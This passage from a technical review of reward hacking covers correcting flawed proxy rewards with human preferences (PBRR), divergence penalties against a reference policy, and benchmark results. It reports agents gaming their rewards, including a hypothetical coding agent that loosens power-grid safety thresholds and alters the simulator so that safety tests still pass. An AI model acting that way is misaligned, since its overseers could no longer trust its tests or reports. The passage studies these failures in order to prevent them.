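- The true return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of d known features.
- The feature vector has length at most B and the weight vector has length at most W, with both limits known.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The fallback is on.

If the method also knows how actions change the environment, then with high probability the regret is at most of order

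C₁ (κ√λ W + κ√d + BW√d) √(Td),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here λ is a regularisation constant, and κ measures how flat the logistic curve can become, since labels reveal little about the size of a gap when the answer is nearly certain. If the method has to learn how the environment behaves, the bound becomes

C₁ (κd√T + H^(3/2) √(|S||A|dTH) + H|S| √(|A|dTH)),

where H is the number of steps in a run, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

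Both bounds on total loss grow with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee had already proved the same rate in 2023 for an algorithm that always compares the most uncertain pair. PBRR's bound is larger by a factor of about C₁, so the theorem limits how much loss using a reference policy can add but doesn't show that using one helps.

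The constants can also be enormous. κ grows roughly as the exponential of BW, from about 405 when BW is 6 to about 485 million when BW is 20. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the growth rate on three random problems with six states and three actions, and the regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of 50,000 rounds. They had to use a much narrower confidence width than the theorem prescribes, because the prescribed width would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

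The main experiments set C₁ to 0, since nobody can list the possibly optimal policies when the reward is a neural network. The bounds don't apply to these experiments. Without the fallback, the average loss in the second decision problem stays at 4 per round, because the agent loses 3 and the reference policy loses 5. Even in the first problem, the average loss is 2.5 per round after the agent has found the best action, since the reference policy keeps running. A separate guarantee covers the version without the fallback by comparing the final agent with the reference policy.

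### How good the reference policy has to be

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised network, and performance was largely unchanged. They conclude that performance depends on how the reference policy's coverage of states and actions compares with the agent's, and that a random policy will be enough for many tasks.

The ten-tomato example suggests why this can work and when it might not. Suppose the reference run waters nothing, so the sprinkler run is better by 3 under the true reward. The simulated judge still picks the reference run about 5% of the time, or in about 17 of 361 comparisons. The proxy assigns almost no probability to even one such answer, so fitting these answers lowers the sprinkler's score. A judge who made no mistakes would always prefer the sprinkler run, as the proxy does, so the labels would give no reason to correct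 the proxy. Success with a reference policy that always does worse than the agent may therefore depend on errors in the simulated labels. A reference policy that sometimes beats the agent is safer, and a guarantee of matching it is also more useful.

People can also compare the agent's runs with each other. When half of each batch consisted of such pairs, early results were worse in the gridworld and pandemic tasks, and performance in the insulin task declined in later rounds. Two runs of one policy often share a flaw, which then cancels out of the comparison, as the sprinkler did. The runs may also be hard to tell apart, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) warns that comparing overly similar trajectories can make labels unreliable. In the pandemic task, though, the mixture eventually did better than PBRR's usual pairs, perhaps because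 an agent that no longer makes gross errors benefits from finer comparisons.

### Whole trajectories or segments

PBRR asks about whole trajectories because people tend to judge short segments by regret and not by the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, measure a segment's regret by how much it reduces the best return still available. When actions have certain outcomes,

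segment regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the value of a state under the best policy. The chance of preferring segment A is then a logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

For example, an agent might lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time.

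Knox and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to collect human judgements of a grid-based delivery game, then tested both models on them. The regret model predicted the judgements better and tended to yield rewards that produced better policies. But it needs the value of each state under a reward that is still being learned, which takes a lot of computation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler, and investigates whether people can learn to label the way a chosen model assumes.

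In some tasks, comparing whole trajectories removes the need to choose between the two models. If actions have deterministic outcomes and two runs start in the same state and finish where no further reward is available, the values at the start cancel and those at the end are zero. The difference in regret is then just the difference in return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore considered simulated labels more realistic for whole trajectories. In their insulin task, however, they cut each run of 5,760 steps into thirds to save memory and still labelled the pieces by summed reward.

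Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that their results were noisy partly because it is hard to tell from a label on a whole trajectory which step was at fault.

### Asking for a better action or a reason

People can also point to the faulty step directly. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) show a person a segment. The person chooses one state and names a better action, or leaves the segment alone if every action was good. In the gridworld, a person could mark the first step at the sprinkler and answer "move up". With 100 steps and three alternative actions at each, the answer can convey about eight bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two runs.

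The method stores what it learns in Q(s, a), the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. For each correction it minimises

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, corrected action),

where the margin is zero for the corrected action and a fixed positive number for every other. If staying at the sprinkler has a value of 60, moving up has a value of 55 and the margin is 1, the loss is 61 − 55 = 6. It reaches zero when moving up leads by at least 1. The agent then trains on the proxy reward while the same loss holds the corrections in place, which spreads their effect to states that nobody labelled.

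With labels on at most 1% of transitions, combining the proxy reward with corrections usually worked better than using either alone. In the Atari game *Boxing*, training on the proxy alone gave a score of 2, corrections alone gave at most 25, and both together gave 62, close to the simulated labeller's 66. Jiang and colleagues also collected 500 corrections from people for each of two tasks. On a simulated highway where the proxy only penalised crashes, a car trained on both the proxy and these corrections crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the corrections.

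This kind of feedback requires people to know what the agent should have done. That is a reasonable expectation for driving, but a single insulin dose is harder to judge because its effects appear much later. The corrections also change only one agent's action values and leave the proxy as it was, so a new agent trained on the same proxy would head for the sprinkler again unless it also received the corrections.

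People can point out a fault by explaining what is wrong, even if they don't know a better action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2023 work by Mahmud and colleagues that uses feature-attribution explanations, which identify the features of a situation that matter. Someone who rejects a run "because of the sprinkler" tells the learner directly what it would otherwise have to infer from comparing two runs of a hundred steps each. This works only if the agent's observations contain features that people can name. A cell in a grid is easy to name, but each state in the pandemic task is described by 312 numbers.

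## Fitting the correction to lower overrated behaviour

When people prefer the run that the proxy reward scores lower, a correction can raise that run's score, lower the rejected run's score, or do both. The choice would not matter if the agent could produce only those two runs, because it would pick the preferred run either way. When other runs are possible, raising the preferred run's score can put it above better runs that people have never seen, whereas lowering the rejected run's score avoids this. PBRR, the method that compares the agent with a reference policy, uses a loss that favours lowering the rejected run's score.

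### Why lowering is usually the better guess

Most known reward hacks exploit a reward that scores bad behaviour too highly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 cases in which agents met the letter of their objective but not its purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge that such overestimates explain most of these cases. In one, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one flipped the red block over instead, because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

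However, the collection is a biased sample of reward errors. Overrated behaviour is often spectacular, but an agent that misses a good solution because the reward underrates it just looks mediocre, so nobody records the error.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy optimistic if it never scores a transition below its true reward. Taken literally, this condition doesn't show whether the proxy scores bad behaviour too high relative to good behaviour, which is what matters. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly. Adding a large enough constant would make almost any proxy optimistic without changing how it ranks runs of equal length.

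Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason to worry more about overrating. They study policy gradient, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In their simplest case, training pushes an answer up or down at a rate of

answer's current probability × (its proxy reward − the average proxy reward).

Training makes an answer that scores below the average less likely whatever its exact score, so underrating it further does little harm. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre but initially more likely answer 0.8, and the rest −1. Training on these true rewards stalled at the mediocre answer. When the researchers changed that answer's reward to −1, the model moved directly to the best answer. Overrating a bad answer, by contrast, can cause reward hacking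 if the answer is rated above the best one, and can slow training even if it is not.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that overestimates are exactly the harmful errors in Shang and colleagues' analysis. This overstates the result, because Shang and colleagues also treat underrating the best answer as harmful. Their proofs also assume a simplified model with a single prompt.

Automatic checks for language models can overrate or underrate answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. In mathematics, underrating is particularly common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rigid matching rules mark many valid answers as wrong, and *TinyV* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to ordinary words in the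 model's answer or the answer key. Lowering the reward for overrated answers would not restore the reward that these valid answers should have earned.

### The three terms of the loss

PBRR divides the labelled pairs into two groups. In an agreeing pair, the original proxy gives the higher return to the run that people preferred. All other pairs are conflicting, apart from ties that the proxy also scores as ties, which count as agreeing. Let g(A) be the total correction over run A, with later steps discounted as in the return. The loss is

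preference loss(proxy + g)
+ λ₁ × average over agreeing pairs of [g(A)² + g(B)²]
+ λ₂ × average over conflicting pairs of g(preferred run)².

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy. The agreement penalty, with weight λ₁, penalises any change to the rewards of runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The preferred-run penalty, with weight λ₂, penalises raising the reward of the run that people chose when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly. Neither penalty applies to the rejected run in a conflicting pair, so most of the correction changes that run's reward. If people call a conflicting pair a tie, it has no preferred run and only the preference loss applies.

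The split always uses the original proxy, not the corrected reward. Otherwise, a conflicting pair would become an agreeing one as soon as the correction succeeded, and the agreement penalty would start pushing the overrated run's reward back up.

The penalties differ from the one derived from a Gaussian prior, which applies to every transition. Without discounting, these penalties are zero for a correction that adds 5 to one step and subtracts 5 from another in the same run.

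The proxy can rank two runs correctly and still score one of them too high, but the agreement penalty treats the scores as correct whenever the ranking is. Suppose the agent waters five tomatoes and then spends 90 steps at the sprinkler, while the reference policy waters three. The proxy scores the runs at 95 and 3, and people also prefer the agent's run. Because the two rankings match, the penalty discourages removing the 90 undeserved points.

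Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let the penalties fade so that the method can still learn the true reward when such assumptions fail. They set

λ₁ = λ₂ = 10 / (number of agreeing pairs collected so far).

Each weight falls from about 0.23 with 43 agreeing pairs to 0.025 with 400. The preference loss also grows with every label because it is a sum, while the penalties are averages. As labels accumulate, the penalties increasingly affect only the choice among corrections that fit the labels about equally well.

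Under this schedule, the penalties last longest where their assumptions are least reliable. A proxy that usually ranks pairs correctly adds agreeing pairs quickly, so its penalties soon fade, while one that is nearly always wrong adds few and keeps its penalties longer. If there are no agreeing pairs, the formula divides by zero. The guarantee that the final agent will match the reference policy also assumes that the weights fall to zero, which happens only if agreeing pairs keep accumulating.

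### One pair under both losses

In a short version of the tomato task, the agent waters one tomato and spends nine steps at the sprinkler. This run's return is 10 under the proxy reward but 1 under the true reward. The reference run waters three tomatoes and has a return of 3 under both. A third run, left out of the comparison, waters the seven tomatoes that the reference policy misses and has a return of 7 under both. We assume that correcting the returns of the two compared runs does not change the third run's return.

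People prefer the reference run, but the proxy scores it 7 points below the sprinkler run, so the preference loss for the pair is about 7. This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so if training adjusts the scores directly, it lowers the sprinkler run's score by as much as it raises the reference run's. When the reference run leads by 2 points, the true gap, the loss has fallen to 0.13, and the scores are 5.5 for the sprinkler run and 7.5 for the reference run.

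Any pair of scores that puts the reference run 2 points ahead fits the label equally well. PBRR's preferred-run penalty is zero only if the reference run keeps its score of 3, so the sprinkler run gets a score of 1.

| Reward | Sprinkler run | Reference run | Run nobody compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Corrected with the preference loss alone | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Corrected with PBRR's loss | 1 | 3 | 7 |
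| True return | 1 | 3 | 7 |

With the preference loss alone, the next agent copies the reference policy and waters three tomatoes, whereas with PBRR's loss it waters seven. If every label favours the reference run, the preference loss also keeps widening the reward gap between the two runs, so further training inflates the reference run's reward even more.

Inconsistent labels make PBRR's advantage smaller. At a true gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 43 of 361 labels will favour the sprinkler run. The original proxy also ranks the sprinkler run first, so these mistakes count as agreeing pairs, and the agreement penalty discourages lowering the sprinkler run's reward. Minimising the full loss then gives the sprinkler run a reward of about 4 and the reference run about 6. The seven-tomato run still comes first, but the reference run has wrongly gained 3 points. In later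 rounds, agreeing pairs that need no correction reduce the influence of such mistakes.

### Removing the penalties

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the same inflation in the gridworld. In the early rounds, people usually preferred the runs of the reference policy, which visits only three tomatoes, so fitting the correction with the preference loss alone assigned high rewards to the steps that policy took. The agent began to visit those tomatoes and did not explore the ones on the right-hand side of the grid. In all four benchmark tasks, the preference loss alone gave less stable training and a lower true return than the full loss.

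Removing one penalty at a time had less consistent effects. In the gridworld and traffic tasks, either penalty was enough on its own. In the pandemic task, removing the agreement penalty did more damage than removing the preferred-run penalty, and the reverse was true in the insulin task. These tests used three random seeds each and were not included in the nine-seed rerun of the main comparison, so the evidence for a difference between the two penalties is only suggestive.

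Outside the traffic task, the loss did not make up for the residual method's uninformative comparisons. The same was true of a variant that compares the agent with the reference policy, as PBRR does, but also penalises the agent for departing from that policy. An agent kept close to the reference policy may not display the behaviour that the proxy overrates, in which case people cannot reject it.

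### When the proxy underrates good behaviour

To test a proxy that breaks the optimism assumption, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the gridworld reward so that it also penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR eventually came close to the best possible performance and still beat the other correction methods, but it needed more preferences than with the original proxy. It could learn that the three tomatoes were valuable only if the runs being compared included them or the network generalised from the other six.

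The unmodified insulin task breaks the assumption because its proxy penalises the best treatments for their cost. PBRR still outperformed all the alternatives. The preferred-run penalty helped most in this task, even though it discourages raising the reward for good behaviour. This may be because the proxy overrates cheap, harmful treatments relative to good ones, so lowering the reward for the cheap ones also makes the good ones more attractive. The agent also starts each round as a copy of the reference policy, which imitates an expert controller, so it begins near reasonable treatment.

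The other two tests are less demanding. In traffic, the researchers removed the part of the true reward that encourages speed, and PBRR repaired the resulting reward after one round of comparisons. In the pandemic task, they made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller. PBRR also performed well here, but shrinking a penalty can only raise a reward, so this proxy is optimistic by their own definition.

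All these proxies still contained useful information. When the researchers used a randomly initialised neural network as the proxy in the gridworld, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. They recommend learning a reward from scratch if the designer cannot supply an informative one.

Only lowering scores also limits what the agent can discover. A label is satisfied once the rejected run scores below the reference run. If the reference run keeps its score, the agent will never choose behaviour that the proxy ranks below that run, however good the behaviour is. In the decision problem that PBRR failed to solve, the proxy ranked the best action below the reference run.

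Showing people the underrated behaviour helps, but PBRR's loss makes poor use of their preferences. Suppose a clinician adds an expensive treatment that the proxy scores at −5, and people prefer it to the agent's treatment, which scores 6. While its penalties are strong, PBRR lowers the score of the agent's treatment below −5 and leaves the expensive one's roughly unchanged, so every mediocre treatment that scores above −5 still ranks ahead of it. Raising the expensive treatment's score above 6 could have ranked it first after one comparison. A designer who suspects that the proxy underrates something important could therefore drop the preferred-run penalty, but the agent might then copy whatever people have been shown.

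## Limiting the agent while its reward is still imperfect

Correcting a reward takes several rounds of human judgement, and an agent can exploit whatever errors remain in the meantime. A designer can instead leave the proxy reward unchanged and train the agent to maximise

proxy return − λ × divergence from the reference policy.

The divergence is zero when the agent behaves like the reference policy and grows as their behaviour becomes more different. The coefficient λ determines how much proxy return the agent must gain to make a departure worthwhile. Language model developers often train models this way, using the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference policy. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(agent's probability / reference policy's probability) over the agent's actions.

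### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

This kind of penalty makes sense only if the proxy is a reasonable guide to the reference policy's own behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* makes that condition precise. For the states and actions that the reference policy encounters, compute

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true],

where σ is a standard deviation and each state-action pair counts in proportion to the discounted time the reference policy spends there. If r is above zero, the function is a correlated proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true return than the reference policy.

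The correlation condition excludes functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Rewards learned from human feedback can meet the condition. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues use a stricter test, which a proxy fails if its return can rise at the expense of true return. Almost every useful proxy fails this test, so it cannot separate dangerous proxies from usable ones. The definition based on a reference policy can, but the result depends on which policy the designer picks. In the ten-tomato example, the sprinkler run waters three tomatoes and lets seven dry out. This counts as reward hacking if the reference policy waters four tomatoes, but not if it waters two.

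### Why the correlation breaks down

The correlation r is calculated only from the reference policy's behaviour. In situations that policy never reaches, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount without changing r. Optimisation pushes the agent towards the highest proxy scores, which may lie in those situations. In the highway merge, average speed and short commutes go together under normal driving because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. An agent that does so is in a situation the correlation didn't cover.

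Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise visits to states and actions that are rare under the reference policy. They use the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average over the agent's time of (agent's share of time / reference policy's share − 1).

They prove that, if the agent never does anything the reference policy never does,

gain in true return / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy return / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

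where both gains are relative to the reference policy. Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). A proxy that correlates better with the true reward therefore needs a weaker penalty.

### A small numerical case

Suppose an agent divides its time between a path, a tomato and a sprinkler. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, but their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 because two tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler. The reference policy spends 50% of its time on the path, 49% at the tomato and 1% at the sprinkler. Its true return is 0.49, and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under this policy is 0.92.

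The table gives the share of time at the tomato, which equals the true return, after training with each penalty.

| λ | KL penalty | √χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 96% |
| 1 | 70% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% |

The agent spends all its time at the sprinkler when the penalty is weak, but when the penalty is strong it behaves like the reference policy and wastes half its time on the path. The useful penalty strengths lie in between, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward has no direct way to find them.

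The same λ has different effects under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare their best results, which are 78% for KL and 96% for χ². The χ² penalty does better because it rises much faster for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. For an agent that is always at the sprinkler, the KL divergence is log(100), or 4.6, while √χ² is about 9.9.

The theorem's formula gives λ = 0.20 here. It guarantees that the true return will rise by at least 0.35, and the actual rise is 0.43. But the formula depends on r, which can't be calculated without the true reward.

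### Penalising states instead of actions

The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. In tasks with many steps, two policies can choose nearly the same actions and end up in very different states. For example, a controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions cannot rule this out. In their construction, an agent starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one. The proxy swaps the rewards of these two states but agrees with the true reward elsewhere, so r stays positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2% takes almost the same actions, but the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states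 drops from a half to about a third. As the discount factor approaches 1, the difference in actions shrinks toward zero, but the loss of time in the good state remains. The proof covers KL, χ² and many other divergences, however the designer scales them.

The distinction disappears when a language model answers a single prompt, because only one sequence of words can produce each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected it to matter once models were trained on long conversations or with tools.

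Penalising states is harder to implement because nobody can directly calculate how often a policy visits each state. The researchers train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between how often the two policies visit a state. In each round of training, they collect runs from both policies, update the discriminator, subtract a penalty from the proxy reward at each step and then update the agent.

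### How well the penalties worked

The table shows the median true return over five training runs, using whichever divergence and coefficient worked best for each kind of penalty.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
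| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. The penalty on states closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 20% in the pandemic task. In the gridworld, the agent trained with this penalty did better than the one trained on the true reward, which evidently had not found the best policy.

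In a fifth task, the researchers trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and used a much larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.2, while training with the KL and χ² penalties increased it to 16.8 and 16.9. In one of the five runs with the KL penalty, the model still hacked its reward, and its answers won only 12% of comparisons with the reference model's. The larger reward model could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so it was a rather weak stand-in for what people want.

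The results depended heavily on the coefficient. In the traffic task, the best coefficient for the χ² penalty on states and actions gave a return of −1.15 thousand. At a quarter of that value, the agent hacked the reward again and the return fell to −54 thousand. At five times the best value, the return was −1.85 thousand. In the insulin task, the policy trained with the strongest such penalty did worse than the reference policy, perhaps because the discriminator's estimates were noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients by looking at the true return, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

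More fundamentally, the penalty treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike. If the agent spends 5% of its time in a cell where the reference policy spends 0.1%, that cell adds 2.5 to χ² whether it contains a sprinkler or a neglected tomato. The theorem also guarantees improvement only for an agent with a positive lower bound. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive lower bound.

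### Training against the worst correlated reward

Training against the worst reward that fits the assumed correlation, as Liu and colleagues do, sounds like one optimisation problem inside another, but the inner problem has a closed-form solution. Let m be the agent's average proxy reward, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The agent then maximises

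r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

This objective differs from the earlier penalty mainly in subtracting m². An agent must depart from the reference policy by some minimum amount to earn more proxy reward, and the objective penalises only the departure beyond that minimum. In the numerical case above, the agent spends 96% of its time at the tomato, compared with 92% under the earlier formula. The objective also gives a tighter guarantee. For the agent trained with λ = 0.20, the guaranteed gain in true return rises from 0.35 to 0.43, which here equals the actual gain.

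The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and chose among them by worst-case return, with choices ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

Their agents had better worst-case returns, but the test somewhat favoured them because their method maximises the worst-case return. Their true returns were similar to those of agents trained with the original penalty. Part of the advantage also came from training the discriminator more thoroughly. With the original, briefer training, the discriminator had not learned to recognise states that the reference policy never reached, so agents still visited them.

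A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. A designer can then read the worst-case weights to see which features leave the agent most exposed. This version did best when its list of features was right, but lost its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list.

### Discounting rewards that seem uncertain

Another way to restrain an agent is to trust the reward less where there are signs that it may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward's influence on training when disagreement is high, either among several networks that estimate the long-run value of an action or among annotators who score the same behaviour.

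The method assumes that the reward's error is no larger than some function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. Using simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with standard algorithms, and almost no safety violations with 10–30% noise added to the annotations. Singha also proves that training with the discount converges to a single solution, but the proof does not show that this solution is good.

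The assumption is doubtful for many known hacks. After an agent has visited the sprinkler a few hundred times, all its value networks will assign the sprinkler a high value, since they all learn from the same proxy. Annotators will also agree if they watch through a camera that makes dry tomatoes look watered. Disagreement reveals a lack of data or an ambiguous task, but not an error that every network and annotator shares. The method is therefore better suited to noisy learned rewards than to a reward that the designer has misspecified with confidence.

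### Fixed rewards and very capable agents

All these experiments used agents of modest ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it has. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

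One example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks once they were known, but could not list every trick in advance.

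Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a safety threshold, which is set somewhere between the expected true rewards of two baseline agents. The first agent knows nothing about the environment and is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. The second skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward and is far worse, because it rearranges the world for no good purpose.

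Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V, U).

Here V is the safety threshold, and U is slightly above the expected result of maximising an arbitrary reward. KL(V, U) is the divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V and U. The highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, is p. A small p raises the requirement because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and must rank safe outcomes above unsafe ones for a huge number of contingencies.

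For example, if V is 0.5 and U is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In real preferences the values are related, since a rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied with power" covers an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, where p is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If an agent could reach some group half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 5 bits. The case for inevitable catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how well a reward generalises,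 which Marklund and colleagues leave largely to future work.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to limit the agent. It proves that, however few bits the proxy contains, there is some proxy and some strength of KL penalty with which the agent does better than an uninformed one, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. The proof does not identify the right strength or show how large the improvement would be.

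### When the reward itself has to change

Restraint is enough when the reference policy is already acceptable and the designer mainly wants it to do more of what it sometimes does well, as with the insulin controller. Restraint also suits a designer who has to deploy an agent before people can judge its behaviour, provided the agent doesn't need to do anything very new.

The reward has to change if the best behaviour is something the reference policy never does, like watering the tomatoes it ignores, or if the proxy is wrong about things the reference policy does often. Suppose that in the numerical case the reference policy spent 40% of its time on the path, 40% at the tomato and 20% at the sprinkler. The correlation would drop to 0.22, and under the theorem's penalty the agent would spend about half its time at the sprinkler. Its true return would rise from 0.40 to 0.49, so this behaviour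 would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, but few designers would accept it.

Correcting the reward can also reduce how much restraint the agent needs. If human feedback raises r from 0.9 to 0.99 and the spread of the proxy's values stays the same, the recommended λ falls by about two thirds. However, correcting the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows leaves r unchanged. To benefit from such a correction, the designer has to replace the reference policy with a newer one whose behaviour people have checked, and then measure departures from the new policy.

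Limiting the agent can hide the behaviour that people need to reject. A designer with a simulator can therefore let the agent exploit the proxy reward in simulation, correct the reward, and apply the penalty only to the deployed agent. Without a simulator, the designer can loosen the penalty a little after each round of feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest using their worst-case feature weights to decide what to ask people about.

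Marklund and colleagues also suggest learning preferences continually while the agent acts. Their bound applies to a reward fixed in advance, for which the designer has to prepare for every contingency. A designer who keeps updating the reward can concentrate on the outcomes the agent can reach. They do not prove that this avoids catastrophe, and it would work only if people could judge a new kind of behaviour before it did serious harm.

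## Experiments comparing correction with learning from scratch

Keeping a flawed proxy makes sense only if correcting it takes fewer human judgements, or gives a better agent, than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell et al. tested this on reward-hacking tasks, where the proxy leads the agent into bad behaviour. Cao et al. and Ni et al. used robot tasks where the proxy mostly leaves something out. Correction usually did better in both settings. However, Residual Reward Models worked well on the robot tasks but did badly on most of the reward-hacking tasks.

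### Four tasks with rewards that agents hack

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three tasks from Pan and colleagues' benchmark and a fourth, the tomato gridworld, in which they rearranged the tomatoes to make the task harder.

| Task | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Resulting hack | Steps per run | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Balance health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions | Omits the political cost | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | 192 | 6,241 |
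| Insulin dosing | Keep the patient's health risk low | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | 5,760 | 1,521 |
| Traffic merging | Short average commute | Measures average speed | Cars block the on-ramp | 300 | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | Visit every tomato | Also rewards the sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 100 | 361 |

The insulin agent treats a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The traffic agent steers a fleet of autonomous cars among simulated human drivers.

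The experiments compared five other methods with PBRR, which corrects the proxy by comparing the agent with a reference policy. Two of the five learn a reward from scratch. The first follows Christiano and colleagues' procedure and collects labels on the pairs of runs on which its reward networks disagree most. The second compares the agent with the reference policy, as PBRR does, but also penalises the agent for departing from that policy. Residual Reward Models and a variant with the same kind of penalty both correct the proxy. The last method collects no labels and trains on the original proxy with a penalty from *Correlated Proxies*.

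These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the value of the proxy, because the first from-scratch method chooses its pairs differently from PBRR and the second restrains its agent with a penalty. The most direct comparison would have been a from-scratch learner that chooses its pairs as PBRR does and has no penalty, but the experiments do not include one.

To put the four tasks on one scale, the researchers converted each true return J(π) to

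score = (J(π) − J(reference policy)) / (J(agent trained on the true reward) − J(reference policy)).

The reference policy therefore scores 0, and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. The researchers also raised every score below −1 to −1 before averaging over random seeds, which keeps the graphs readable but hides the size of the worst failures. For example, with the traffic returns that Laidlaw and colleagues reported, an agent trained on the unpenalised proxy would score about −41 but count as −1 in the average. If two runs scored 0.9 and a third scored −41, the plotted average would be 0.27 instead of −13. An appendix gives the raw returns.

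### Where PBRR led and where it tied

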